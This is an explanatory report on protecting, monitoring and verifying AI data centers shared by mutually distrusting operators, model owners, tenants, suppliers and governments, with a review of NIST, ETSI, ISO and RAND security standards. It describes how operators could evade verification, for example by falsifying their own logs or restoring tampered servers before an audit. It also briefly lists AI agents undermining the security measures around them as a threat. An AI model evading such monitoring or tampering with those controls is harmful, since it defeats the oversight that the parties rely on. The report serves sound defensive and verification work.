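# Monitoring, Verifying and Securing AI Infrastructure When Operators and Suppliers Are Not All Trusted

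## The parties, the layers and the basic terms

AI infrastructure consists of the buildings, power supply, chips, networks and software that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Often no single organization owns all of it. One firm designs the chips, another assembles the servers, a third runs the data center, and the company whose model runs on the machines may be in a different country. This infrastructure is a *mixed-trust environment* when at least one of the parties sharing it has reason not to trust what another says. The reasons range from ordinary commercial secrecy to one government's suspicion that another is breaking a treaty.

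Much of the concern is about *model weights*, the numbers that training produces and that hold a model's abilities, so anyone who copies them has the model. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information from industry, lists theft of weights first among possible attacks. It also lists exposure of the data that a system processes, interference with the system's behavior or service, and damage by AI agents to the security measures around them.

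### An example: one model, a foreign data center, several customers

Suppose a US company has trained a large language model and wants to serve it abroad. It puts a copy into a data center that a foreign company owns and runs. The US company is the *model owner* and the foreign company is the *operator*. The data center's machines contain several thousand accelerators, which are chips specialized for the arithmetic of AI, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). A US chip maker designed the chips and a server maker in a third country mounted them on boards, so both are *suppliers* to the operator. A hospital group, a bank and a government ministry send requests to the model. They are *tenants*, customers whose data pass through the same machines. Two governments also want to check what the machines do. The US government let the chips leave the country on conditions, and a rival government has signed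 an agreement with the host country that limits the training of very large models.

Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, comes close to this arrangement. According to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the Emirati company G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the accelerators, Cisco supplies the connectivity, and UAE agencies and businesses are the expected customers. G42 leads the wider consortium under a framework between the US and UAE governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also mentions coordination with the US government. However, OpenAI both owns the model and jointly operates the cluster, whereas the example gives those roles to different parties, which raises harder questions. The Straits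 Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites six people who told Reuters that the UAE was revising the surrounding five-gigawatt project after the Iran war.

### The three-way trust dilemma

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a "trust dilemma" among tenants, model owners and operators. Tenants need their applications and data to stay private, model owners need to protect weights and algorithms, and operators need to keep malicious code out of the data center. The paper is draft SP 800-239 of July 2026, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. (The center appears in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)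 The draft credits the idea to an Nvidia white paper, and Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the distrust between each pair of parties.

In the example, the operator's administrators have full rights over the machines, and an ordinary server holds the weights unencrypted in memory while the model runs, so the model owner cannot rule out that someone will copy them. The operator has to run software it did not write, and a job from the model owner or a tenant could break out of its enclosure and take over the host. The hospital has to worry that the operator could read patient records during processing and that the model owner could keep or misuse them.

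Tenants can do harm too. In a distillation attack, a tenant asks the model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Tenants can also spy on one another through shared hardware.

Nvidia's proposed remedy is *confidential computing*, which processes data inside a protected hardware area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that the machine's operator should be unable to read. It addresses the first worry better than the others. Nvidia concedes that an operator can still refuse to run a job or stop it midway, and that the protection does not cover flaws in the application or traffic between applications. Shutting out the operator also does not stop the model owner's software from passing on the hospital's prompts. *Tyche* (2025), a design for isolating programs in the cloud, addresses this problem under what it calls full mutual distrust. The tenant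 gets a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own memory), and the model runs in a second protected area with no direct channel to the operator's software. All the model's output must pass through the tenant's virtual machine. Before sending the encrypted weights, the model owner checks that nobody else can read the area that will hold them.

The triangle has no corner for the chip maker, although the idea came from one. The chip maker designs the circuits and supplies the lowest layer of software, and every protection just described depends on both. *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential computing in public clouds, states that when customers no longer have to trust the cloud operator, the hardware vendor is the party they still have to trust. A deliberate back door in the chip, or in the server maker's board, would defeat the protections of both the tenant and the model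 owner.

Governments are also missing from it. The exporting government can cut off supply. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) describes a US rule of July 2026 that lets G42 and Core42, the UAE's two flagship AI computing companies, buy advanced American chips without an export license until 6 April 2027, unless the US Bureau of Industry and Security decides otherwise. After that, they must either have become US companies or go through an advisory procedure, and the rule does not specify what becoming a US company involves. The host government can give orders to the operator. A foreign inspector may learn more than the inspection requires. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for recording a cluster's traffic, therefore assumes that the inspecting side may try to steal the inspected company's secrets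 and requires a device that prevents this.

### The layers, from the building to the gateway

What each party can do depends on which part of the data center it controls. The table lists the layers from the bottom up and assigns them to the parties as in the example. Other contracts may divide them differently.

| Layer | Who controls it | Who must rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Site and staff | Operator, under the host country's law | All other parties |
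| Power and cooling controls | Operator and its building contractors | Model owner and tenants, for uninterrupted service |
| Chips and boards | Chip maker and server maker | All other parties, the operator included |
| Firmware | Suppliers write it, the operator installs it | Model owner, tenants, any verifier |
| Host software | Operator | Model owner and tenants |
| Internal network | Operator, with equipment from a supplier | Model owner, tenants, any verifier of traffic |
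| Storage | Operator | Model owner for weights, tenants for data |
| Model and workload | Model owner | Tenants for answers and privacy, operator for harmless code |
| Access gateway | Model owner or operator, by contract | Tenants, and whichever of the two does not run it |

A technician who can walk up to a server can attach a probe to it or carry off a disk, so the protection that the layers above can provide depends on who controls the site. This layer also covers physical attack. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon Web Services' data center zones in the UAE. According to EnterpriseAM, the company said in September that it could not restore data and resources that existed in only one of its zones there. Door locks and cooling plant are *operational technology*, programmable equipment that senses or changes the physical world; NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*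 (2026) counts building automation and physical access control among its examples. An attacker who takes over the cooling can halt the chips without breaking into a server. Guo and Tomlinson leave these two layers, along with supply chains and personnel, to a companion effort.

*Firmware* is the low-level software that starts and controls a device, beneath the operating system. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own firmware, which lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system, can install other firmware and change how the machine starts, and collects readings of temperature, fan speed and power draw. An intruder who takes it over operates beneath the host's security programs, and malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. The controller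 also matters for verification, because a foreign government that receives its power readings gets them through a component that the operator administers.

Host software includes the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine into several virtual ones. Operators may share an accelerator among customers to keep it busy, and if the software fails to clear the accelerator's memory between jobs, one customer may find remnants of another's data there. The internal network connects thousands of accelerators fast enough for them to work on one model, so it can also move a stolen copy very quickly. Storage holds training data, the intermediate copies of the model that engineers save during training, and the weights when no accelerator has them loaded. Encrypting the disks helps the model owner only as long as the operator does not have the key.

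At the top layer, tenants cannot see which model answers them, so a model owner could swap in a cheaper one, or an intruder could alter the weights, without their knowing. The gateway receives requests and routes them to the machines. Guo and Tomlinson advise logging queries and answers there to catch distillation attacks, but this conflicts with the hospital's interest in keeping its prompts confidential, because the log is another copy of them.

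### Protecting, monitoring and verifying

Protecting a system means making it hard for anyone to steal from it, alter it or stop it. *Monitoring* means continuously recording what the system does to notice anything the rules do not allow. *Verification* means checking a specific claim with evidence that the claimant could not easily have forged. The *prover* makes the claim and the *verifier* checks it. The UK government lists research on all three: controls against copying weights, detection of intruders on the links between accelerators, and ways to confirm that a machine runs exactly the approved weights. Guo and Tomlinson recommend "verification-by-design", which uses the term more broadly than here to include early testing, monitoring and compliance checks.

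A data center can do very well on the first task and fail the third. Suppose the operator in the example has screened its guards, encrypted its disks, cut the cluster off from the internet and kept complete logs. The rival government asks whether the accelerators trained a model above the agreed limit last March. The operator says no and produces the logs, but it wrote them itself and could have falsified them. The measures that protect against thieves also keep inspectors out, and letting inspectors in would expose the model owner's weights and the hospital's records.

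*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out one proposed way around this, in which the verifier reruns random samples of the declared work (*recomputation*) on equipment that does not reveal the prover's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that recomputation needs a data center which both sides trust not to leak, and calls this "a tall order". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would have the chip itself keep receipts of its work and automatically turn them into a plain answer, such as whether a run stayed under the limit, so that the receipts never leave the machine. Where automation fails, a human inspector could read the receipts in a supervised room and leave with only what they remember. This exposes more than an automatic answer would, and it depends on the inspector's good faith.

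Monitoring can fall short of verification even when nobody can tamper with the instrument. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyzes a verifier whose only instrument is a perfectly trustworthy power meter outside the chip. The prover controls the workload, the number formats, the clock speeds and the machine's idle states. The verifier sees only total power, and cannot separate the rate of operations from the power each operation uses or from overhead. A steady reading of ten megawatts, for example, would fit both the declared job and a quite different job that draws the same power. The analysis therefore has to assume that the declared computation ran, and leaves it to other methods to check this.

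### Terms for the tools of checking

A *root of trust* is a small component, usually in hardware, that the parties assume is correct and that later checks rely on. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* includes the phrase "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The *trusted computing base* is larger and comprises all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a particular claim to hold. For the claim that nobody at the data center reads the hospital's records, the trusted computing base on ordinary servers includes the operator's hypervisor and operating system as well as the firmware and the chips. Confidential computing is supposed to remove the operator's software from this list, while the chip maker's hardware and firmware stay on it. However, *SoK* finds a mismatch between the theoretical guarantee and the way public clouds implement it, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*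 (2026) describes the leading products as essentially joint work by hardware vendors and cloud operators, so the customer can't cleanly choose to trust one instead of the other.

*Attestation* is a signed report from hardware about which software and settings it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a case close to the running example. A manufacturer wants to run its model on customers' devices without letting the customers inspect it, so it releases the decryption key only after a device has passed attestation. The document also distinguishes trust, which is a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system that may inform the choice. An attestation report is limited evidence about trustworthiness, because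 the program it correctly identifies may have a serious flaw.

A *commitment* fixes a record now without revealing it. The prover computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the record, and hands over only the hash. The prover can't later substitute a different record without being detected, because finding one with the same hash is computationally infeasible. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the operator would hand over hashes of the cluster's traffic and keep the traffic in storage. The verifier could later challenge any of the hashes at its own pace, and a secure cluster that the verifier trusts would check the stored data against the hash without showing anyone the contents. A commitment prevents later changes to the record but doesn't show that the record was true when the operator made it.

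A *side channel* is an unintended leak of information. NIST names timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as possible sources. For example, a tenant might infer something about a neighbor's work from small delays on a chip they share. A verifier can also use these physical traces, as in the power meter example, so shielding that protects the model owner may also remove a source of evidence.

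### Kinds of evidence

Standards documents state what an authority asks for, but not whether any data center complies. Engineering designs show how a protection or a check could work if its assumptions hold, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the mechanism. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts the main ways of checking an AI service by what they assume. Trusted execution environments are fast but require trust in the hardware vendor. Running the same job with several providers and settling disputes between them requires at least one honest provider. Statistical fingerprints of a model's inner activity take little computation but leave some chance of error. Cryptographic proofs do not depend on the hardware, but they require a lot of computation.

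Laboratory tests show what happened to a given device or method under a stated *threat model*, a list of what an attacker can and will do. For example, *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) tests a way of hiding prompts from a cloud provider that is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it may try to read the prompts but follows the protocol, because customers would leave if they caught it tampering. This assumption is reasonable for a large commercial cloud but weaker for an operator whose government has ordered it to cheat.

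Field measurements test a method against real distances, networks and equipment, usually in a small number of places. Operating services and pilots show that somebody can run a method in practice. This is useful evidence because *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and production systems, even though Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. Descriptions of such services often come from the companies that sell them. Incidents are the most direct evidence that a supplier, an operator or a tenant can fail the others, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because a theft that nobody notices is never reported.

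## What existing security standards require at each layer

A party that distrusts the others needs to know who a security standard applies to and what proof of compliance an outsider can get. Most of the standards that data centers follow today began as guidance for organizations that wanted to protect their own systems. They require the operator to follow good practice, and the operator's own records generally count as proof, with exceptions mostly for hardware.

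### The US control catalog and its supercomputer overlay

The US standards start with SP 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls that NIST maintains for federal agencies. Each control is a numbered requirement, such as AC-2 on managing user accounts or PE-3 on controlling entry to a building. Agencies adopt only part of the catalog. For each system, an agency rates the harm a breach would do as low, moderate or high, then starts from the matching set of controls, called a baseline, in a companion document, SP 800-53B. US law requires federal agencies to follow this process. Private companies can follow it voluntarily, and a contract with an agency may require them to.

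An *overlay* adapts a baseline to one kind of system. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), draft SP 800-234, does this for the clusters on which laboratories run large simulations and increasingly train AI models. It uses the four zones defined in NIST's SP 800-223. Users and administrators log in through the access zone. The management zone holds the job scheduler and the tools for configuration and monitoring, the computing zone holds the processors and their fast network, and the data storage zone holds the file systems. The zones face different threats, so the overlay can set rules for each one without slowing down the whole machine.

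The overlay contains the 287 controls of the moderate baseline plus AC-10, which limits how many sessions a user can have open at once. It adds guidance or discussion to 60 controls and leaves the rest, about four in five, unchanged. CM-11, on user-installed software, has separate guidance for every zone. SC-4, on data leaking through shared resources, is the control relevant to data left in an accelerator's memory, and it has guidance only for the computing zone. The overlay adds nothing to the nine personnel controls, and among the physical controls it adds only to those on emergency power and water damage.

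The choice of the moderate baseline matters in a mixed-trust environment, above all for logs. At that level an organization must protect its logs from tampering and let only some of its administrators manage them. SP 800-53B requires organizations to protect logs with cryptography, keep them on a separate machine and be able to prove who took an action only for high-impact systems. Guo and colleagues also write that a cluster with several tenants may need its own overlay, and the running example is such a cluster.

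An organization uses an assessment to show that it meets the controls. The moderate baseline calls for independent assessors, but this means only that they have no conflict of interest over the system, and they may come from another part of the same organization. They examine documents, interview staff and test mechanisms, then report to the organization and to the official who decides whether the system may run. The hospital in the example could not repeat the tests, and would see the report only if the operator shared it.

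### The draft for AI data centers

Guo and Tomlinson apply the same four zones to AI data centers in draft SP 800-239 and find that the access zone has changed most. A scientific cluster admits a limited group of researchers, whereas an AI gateway accepts requests from outside applications and has to filter them and count their tokens. Special nodes also move large datasets in and out, and the draft suggests capping the speed of these connections at some high-security sites. A one-terabyte copy of a model would take 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line but about 28 hours under a cap of ten megabytes per second, which might give staff time to detect the transfer.

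Several threats in the draft affect who can be trusted. Companies now link data centers by fiber to train one model at several sites, so internal network traffic leaves the building and an attacker can intercept it between sites. Researchers have adapted Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells, to GPUs and used it to badly degrade the accuracy of models on them. A hostile tenant might therefore damage a model that it cannot read. Guo and Tomlinson also class autonomous AI agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors. *Silent data corruption* can occur without an attacker, when a defective chip that passed factory testing returns a wrong result without reporting an error. This complicates verification by recomputation, since a mismatch between two runs does not by itself show that the operator cheated.

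The recommendations fall under six headings, including stronger protection of the gateway, more monitoring, and final human approval for critical actions such as deploying a new model. Guo and Tomlinson object to audits that rely on snapshots, because models and data change continuously. They want automatic logs at every point where data moves, and custody records that trace data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Such custody records require much more than an access log does. They also recommend confidential computing, and explicitly list data center operators among the parties it should keep out.

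Guo and Tomlinson intend their "verification-by-design" to build trust among users, operators and exporters. Security standards do not usually address exporters, but one of the outsiders in the running example is an exporting government. Guo and Tomlinson do not specify what an exporter would receive or how it could tell real monitoring results from invented ones. The publication page for their draft also lists no control families, so an assessor cannot yet audit a data center against it.

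According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the program of a workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026, included all the layers that the draft leaves out, from the site to personnel. NIST, which maintains the catalog, concludes in the draft that established standards, guidelines and best practices for AI data center security are lacking.

Comments closed on September 25, 2026, and no revised version appears to have been published by early November. On November 2 NIST announced a related report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.) MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise the incident guide SP 800-61 and perhaps to extend the log guide SP 800-92 to cover model events, provenance and forensic evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST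 Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that participants wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. A notification term could help the hospital considerably, because it may otherwise never learn of a breach at the operator.

NIST is also preparing SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) describes them as practical measures for organizations that deploy AI. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile covers securing AI components, defending with AI and resisting AI-enabled attacks. Both the overlays and the profile concern AI systems and their users more than the data centers that run those systems.

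### ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms

ETSI, a European standards organization, has gone further on the machines themselves. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), known as TS 104 033, covers the hardware, the basic software and the software on which AI applications run. ETSI announced it on June 2, eight weeks before the NIST draft appeared. This slightly qualifies NIST's verdict, although a specification that new is hardly established. ETSI took the threat analysis unchanged from its earlier *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023).

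The specification is for the designers of platforms, not the companies that run them. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a designer can claim conformity while ignoring every recommendation. The strict requirements include disabling debugging ports after manufacture, prohibiting remote access with root privileges (complete control of the system), and providing secure boot, which checks software before starting it.

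ETSI also requires platforms to isolate tenants that share an accelerator. Neither of two tenants on one chip may access the other's share of processing units and memory, or exceed its own quota. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that the hardware separate them by reserving circuits and memory for each tenant instead of having them take turns. These detailed requirements appear in a passage labeled as an example, so a reluctant vendor could claim they are not binding. A platform must also prevent tenants from accessing one another's content. ETSI recommends that tenants manage their own keys and that it be difficult for them even to infer that other tenants exist.

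Hardware-bound decryption would matter more to the model owner. It encrypts the weights so that only a platform with a designated accelerator can decrypt them, which makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere. ETSI only recommends this, and intends it for edge computing, where a model owner permits its model to run on particular devices outside a large data center. It does not stop an operator from reading the weights on the designated machine after decryption. For that stage, ETSI requires isolated processing environments but only recommends protecting the connection between the main processor and the accelerator.

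Similarly, ETSI requires a platform to log events that concern AI assets and prevent unauthorized access to the log, but only recommends making entries unalterable. An annex outlines a method in which the platform hashes the entries and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, whose single top value changes if any entry changes. A verifier who received that value promptly could use it as a commitment. In ETSI's design, however, the platform itself checks the log on request and reports the result to the user. ETSI also recommends a link to a trusted third party that can store logs, but the reason it gives is a shortage of local storage, not distrust of the operator.

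A *model bill of materials* is an inventory of what went into a model, such as its training and test data, any earlier model that it builds on, its structure and its accuracy. Platforms can again choose whether to issue signed proofs for these inventories, but those that do must supply and protect the signing key. The developer submits the inventory, the platform returns a signed proof, and an investigator can later confirm that nobody has altered the inventory. The proof does not show that the inventory was complete, so a developer who omits a dataset will still get a valid proof. ETSI warns that the inventory can also help attackers, and suggests dividing it into public and restricted items. It leaves the format of the proof to later work.

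For confidential computing, an annex describes how the platform sets up a protected environment:

1. An administrator asks for the environment.
2. A security module on the host measures its own side, which means taking fingerprints of what is running there, and sets up its half.
3. It asks a matching module on the accelerator to do the same and return the measurement.
4. The host module checks that measurement. If the policy calls for encryption, the two modules agree on a key.
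5. The host module informs the management software that the environment is ready.

Every participant in this exchange except the administrator is a component of the platform. ETSI allows either remote attestation, which sends the evidence to an outsider, or local attestation, in which one part of the machine verifies another. A model owner in another country needs remote attestation and would have to ask for it in the contract.

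A further annex describes a sample deployment that only the owner of the protected environment can enter, which excludes the root and hypervisor administrators. Here ETSI treats the operator's own staff as a possible threat. But the annex is informative, so a product can conform without following it.

An outsider would also have trouble testing conformity. ETSI describes the links between the platform's internal modules as neither directly visible nor testable, and it lets vendors merge the modules. In March 2026 the drafters changed "shall" to "should" in the annex that defines them. ETSI also suggests using the baseboard management controller to restore a platform after an attack. Recovery would then depend on the integrity of that controller, which is also a target for intruders.

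### Gaps in the common standards

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares widely used standards with the way AI training clusters work to find where the standards' assumptions about architecture, enforcement and visibility don't hold. The standards include NIST's SP 800-53 and Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001, the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices and SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a service company. The paper covers only data centers with one owner and one tenant that train frontier models, so it finds six gaps even without considering that some operators or suppliers may be untrusted.

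Ordinary defenses inspect what enters and leaves a network, but the bulk of the traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators, where there is often no point at which to inspect or block it. The volume of this traffic also weakens detection, because monitoring tools that work in an office network may not keep up. Stopping a run to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

The management network is another weak point, because an intruder who controls it can spread from one machine to the whole cluster. Accelerators, network cards and switches all run firmware that has to work correctly, and so few vendors make them that buyers have little power to demand improvements. Checkpoints, the intermediate copies of the model saved during training, are useful as backups but also portable, and the standards lack adequate protections specific to them.

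The last gap is in physical security, where data center standards rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic emissions, except at classified sites. The overlay by Guo and colleagues has the same gap, since its list omits PE-19, the SP 800-53 control on information leaking through these emissions.

As a stopgap, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high-impact baseline of SP 800-53B and recording where an AI cluster needs substitute controls. It also recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and the management network as the most sensitive tier. Guo and colleagues chose the moderate baseline because it suits a wide range of scientific clusters. For a company that guards frontier weights against foreign states, the high baseline seems a better starting point, if only because its rules on logs are stricter. The gap analysis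 compares documents, so it does not show that data centers lack these protections. An operator may have devised its own, but outsiders would then have no common standard for judging them.

### Standards for the other layers

SP 800-207, NIST's guide to *zero trust*, covers the network. Under zero trust, being inside the network is not enough to gain access. A policy engine decides on each request, and an enforcement point between the user and the resource carries out the decision. Guo and Tomlinson recommend this approach, but the model owner must still trust the operator, because the organization that owns the network also runs the policy engine. In the example, the operator could grant itself access to the stored weights, and the system would be working as designed. The guide recommends logging and auditing rule changes in case an administrator makes them improperly.

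SP 800-161 covers how a buyer should assess suppliers, what to write into their contracts, and how to keep watching for tampered or counterfeit parts. It applies to suppliers only through those contracts. Because there are so few vendors of AI hardware, even a large operator may not get the terms it wants.

FIPS 140-3 sets requirements for cryptographic modules, the components that hold keys and encrypt data. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart then publish a certificate. Of the four security levels, Level 2 requires that tampering leave traces. Level 3 requires the module to erase its secret keys when someone opens it, and Level 4 adds protection against manipulation through voltage and temperature. The upper levels do not depend on the operator being honest, since the person who opens the module could well be the operator's technician. However,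 they protect the keys inside the module, not model weights that have already reached an accelerator's memory.

The main reference for power and cooling is IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. It divides duties among the plant owner, the companies that install and maintain the plant's systems, and product makers. The plant owner divides the plant into zones and assigns each a target security level. The four levels range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against attackers with extensive resources, and are separate from RAND's scale for model weights. The model owner has no say in the targets unless its contract gives it one, even though its service stops when the cooling does.

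ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers the AI system itself and was followed by the European standard EN 304 223, which has the same title. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* counts 13 core principles and 72 trackable principles in the 2025 text, across five phases from design to end of life. ETSI's later platform specification maps its provisions onto EN 304 223 and gives the computing platform the role of "system operator". The mapping therefore doesn't distinguish the machine from the company that runs it, which is the distinction a model owner who distrusts that company most needs.

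The security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) applies to companies that provide the most capable models. A signatory sets a security goal, in which it specifies the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders, and protects its unreleased weights to meet that goal. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet duties that are mandatory under the EU's AI Act. If the model owner in the example signed, it would have to impose these requirements on the foreign operator by contract.

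ISO/IEC 27001 applies across all the layers. It requires an organization to run an *information security management system*, in which it identifies its risks, decides how to treat each one, assigns responsibility and reviews the results. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a comparable system for developing and using AI. Independent certification bodies audit organizations against both standards.

### Which party the standards assume to be honest

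The table follows the layers of the previous section, with a row each for key storage and for the organization as a whole.

| Layer | Standard | Party bound | Party assumed honest | Evidence produced | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and staff | SP 800-53, physical and personnel controls | Operator | Operator's management | Entry and screening records, assessor's report | Binding for US federal systems, otherwise by choice or contract |
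| Power and cooling controls | IEC 62443 | Operator, installers and product makers, each under its own part | Operator, which sets the target level | Certificates and audit reports | Voluntary unless a law or contract demands it |
| Chips and boards | SP 800-161 | Buyer | Buyer | Supplier assessments and contract terms | Guidance for US agencies, voluntary for others |
| Key storage in hardware | FIPS 140-3 | Maker of the module | Maker, for units that nobody tested | Public certificate for a version of the module | Binding where US agencies protect sensitive data with cryptography |
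| Firmware | ETSI TS 104 033, secure boot | Platform designer | Platform designer and chip maker | Boot measurements | Voluntary |
| Host software and shared accelerators | ETSI TS 104 033, isolation | Platform designer | Operator, except in an informative annex | Isolation settings, attestation if the parties want it | Voluntary |
| Internal network | SP 800-207 | Owner of the network | Whoever runs the policy engine | Access decisions and logs | Guidance, voluntary for companies |
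| Storage | Draft SP 800-234 | Operator | Operator | Logs, assessor's report | Voluntary for companies |
| Model and workload | EN 304 223 and the EU code of practice | Developers and system operators; for the code, model providers | Whoever keeps the records | Audit trail, documentation for the EU | Voluntary, though the code supports binding duties |
| Access gateway | Draft SP 800-239 | Nobody yet | Operator | Logs of queries and answers | Voluntary for companies |
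| Whole organization | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Organization that seeks the certificate | Its management | Certificate and supporting documents | Voluntary |

Eight of the eleven rows rely on the operator, if we count the buyer of chips and the owner of the network, who would both be the operator in the example. This supports the hypothesis that most standards assume an honest operator, though they do guard against the operator's employees. SP 800-53 separates duties so that no one person can complete a sensitive task alone, and it requires logs of what privileged users do. But the standards assume that the organization as a whole wants its systems to be secure. That assumption fails if the host government orders the operator to copy the weights, or if the operator's management conceals a training run, because the standards then leave the records in the hands of the people who would falsify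 them.

Three texts depart at least partly from the assumption that the operator is trusted: the NIST draft where it recommends confidential computing, ETSI's informative annex, and the upper levels of FIPS 140-3. All of them rely on hardware, and therefore on its maker, to keep the operator out. SP 800-161 does not assume that suppliers are trustworthy, but its tools for checking them are meant for the buyer. The model owner and the hospital did not buy the chips, so they would have to rely on the operator's checks.

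### What a certificate tells the model owner

If the foreign operator has a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an outside body has examined its management system within a stated scope and found that it meets the standard. The body normally returns every year and repeats the full audit every three years. A supporting *statement of applicability* lists the controls that the operator has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out. This is useful to a US model owner who doesn't know the company, because an operator that screens staff, removes old accounts and rehearses its response to incidents is less likely to lose the weights through carelessness. The model owner should read the scope first, because a certificate may cover the company's headquarters but not the hall that holds the accelerators.

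The certificate does not describe any particular machine. Auditors work from samples and spend much of their time on documents and interviews. If the cluster had 500 servers and the operator had altered five of them to copy weights from memory, an auditor who inspected 25 servers at random would have about a 77 percent chance of selecting none of the five. Even if the sample included one, the auditor might see nothing wrong when comparing its settings with the operator's own configuration records, and an operator who knew the date of the visit could restore all five beforehand.

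A FIPS 140-3 certificate is more direct evidence about the hardware, because a laboratory has tested an actual device. It covers only a particular version of the module, so a firmware update may leave the module uncovered. The model owner can check version numbers against the public list of validated modules, but must still find out whether the unit in the rack is genuine and whether the servers use it to protect the encryption keys for the weights.

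Remote attestation checks individual machines. The model owner can demand a report from each of the 500 servers before it releases the decryption key, and again every day, which no auditor could do. But an attestation report doesn't cover the guards, the backup tapes or a server that the operator never connected, and the model owner still has to trust the chip maker. Neither certification nor attestation can therefore replace the other. A sensible contract for the model owner would require attestation, a certificate whose scope names the right building, and incident reporting.

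The certificate barely helps the rival government find out whether the operator exceeded the agreed limit on the size of training runs last March. ISO/IEC 27001 has no requirement about training run size, so the operator could have secretly exceeded the limit and still conformed to the standard.

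## Engineering designs for the highest security levels

Design studies for the highest security levels start from the attacker rather than from good practice. They assume a determined foreign state with years to prepare, examine what would keep it out, and drop any features of a normal data center that conflict with that.

### The five levels and their attackers

Most of this work uses the security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organization RAND (2024) of how attackers could steal weights. The study sorts attacking operations into five *operational capacities*, OC1 to OC5, by their money, staff, expertise and existing access. Each security level has the same number as the attackers it should stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

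| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
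| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to a military takeover of the site. The experts helped estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters scored above 1. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only defended itself against criminals may never have considered them.

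The levels are expert judgments, and they are least certain at the top. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions reflect this by saying that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND also states that its lists of measures are not a compliance regime, so a company's claim to have reached SL4 does not mean anybody has certified it.

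Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign nation that tries to copy the weights in secret. RAND warns that organizations will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power for operations on their own soil. In the running example, the weights are in another country, in a building that a foreign company controls, so measures that qualify as SL4 in the United States might not qualify there.

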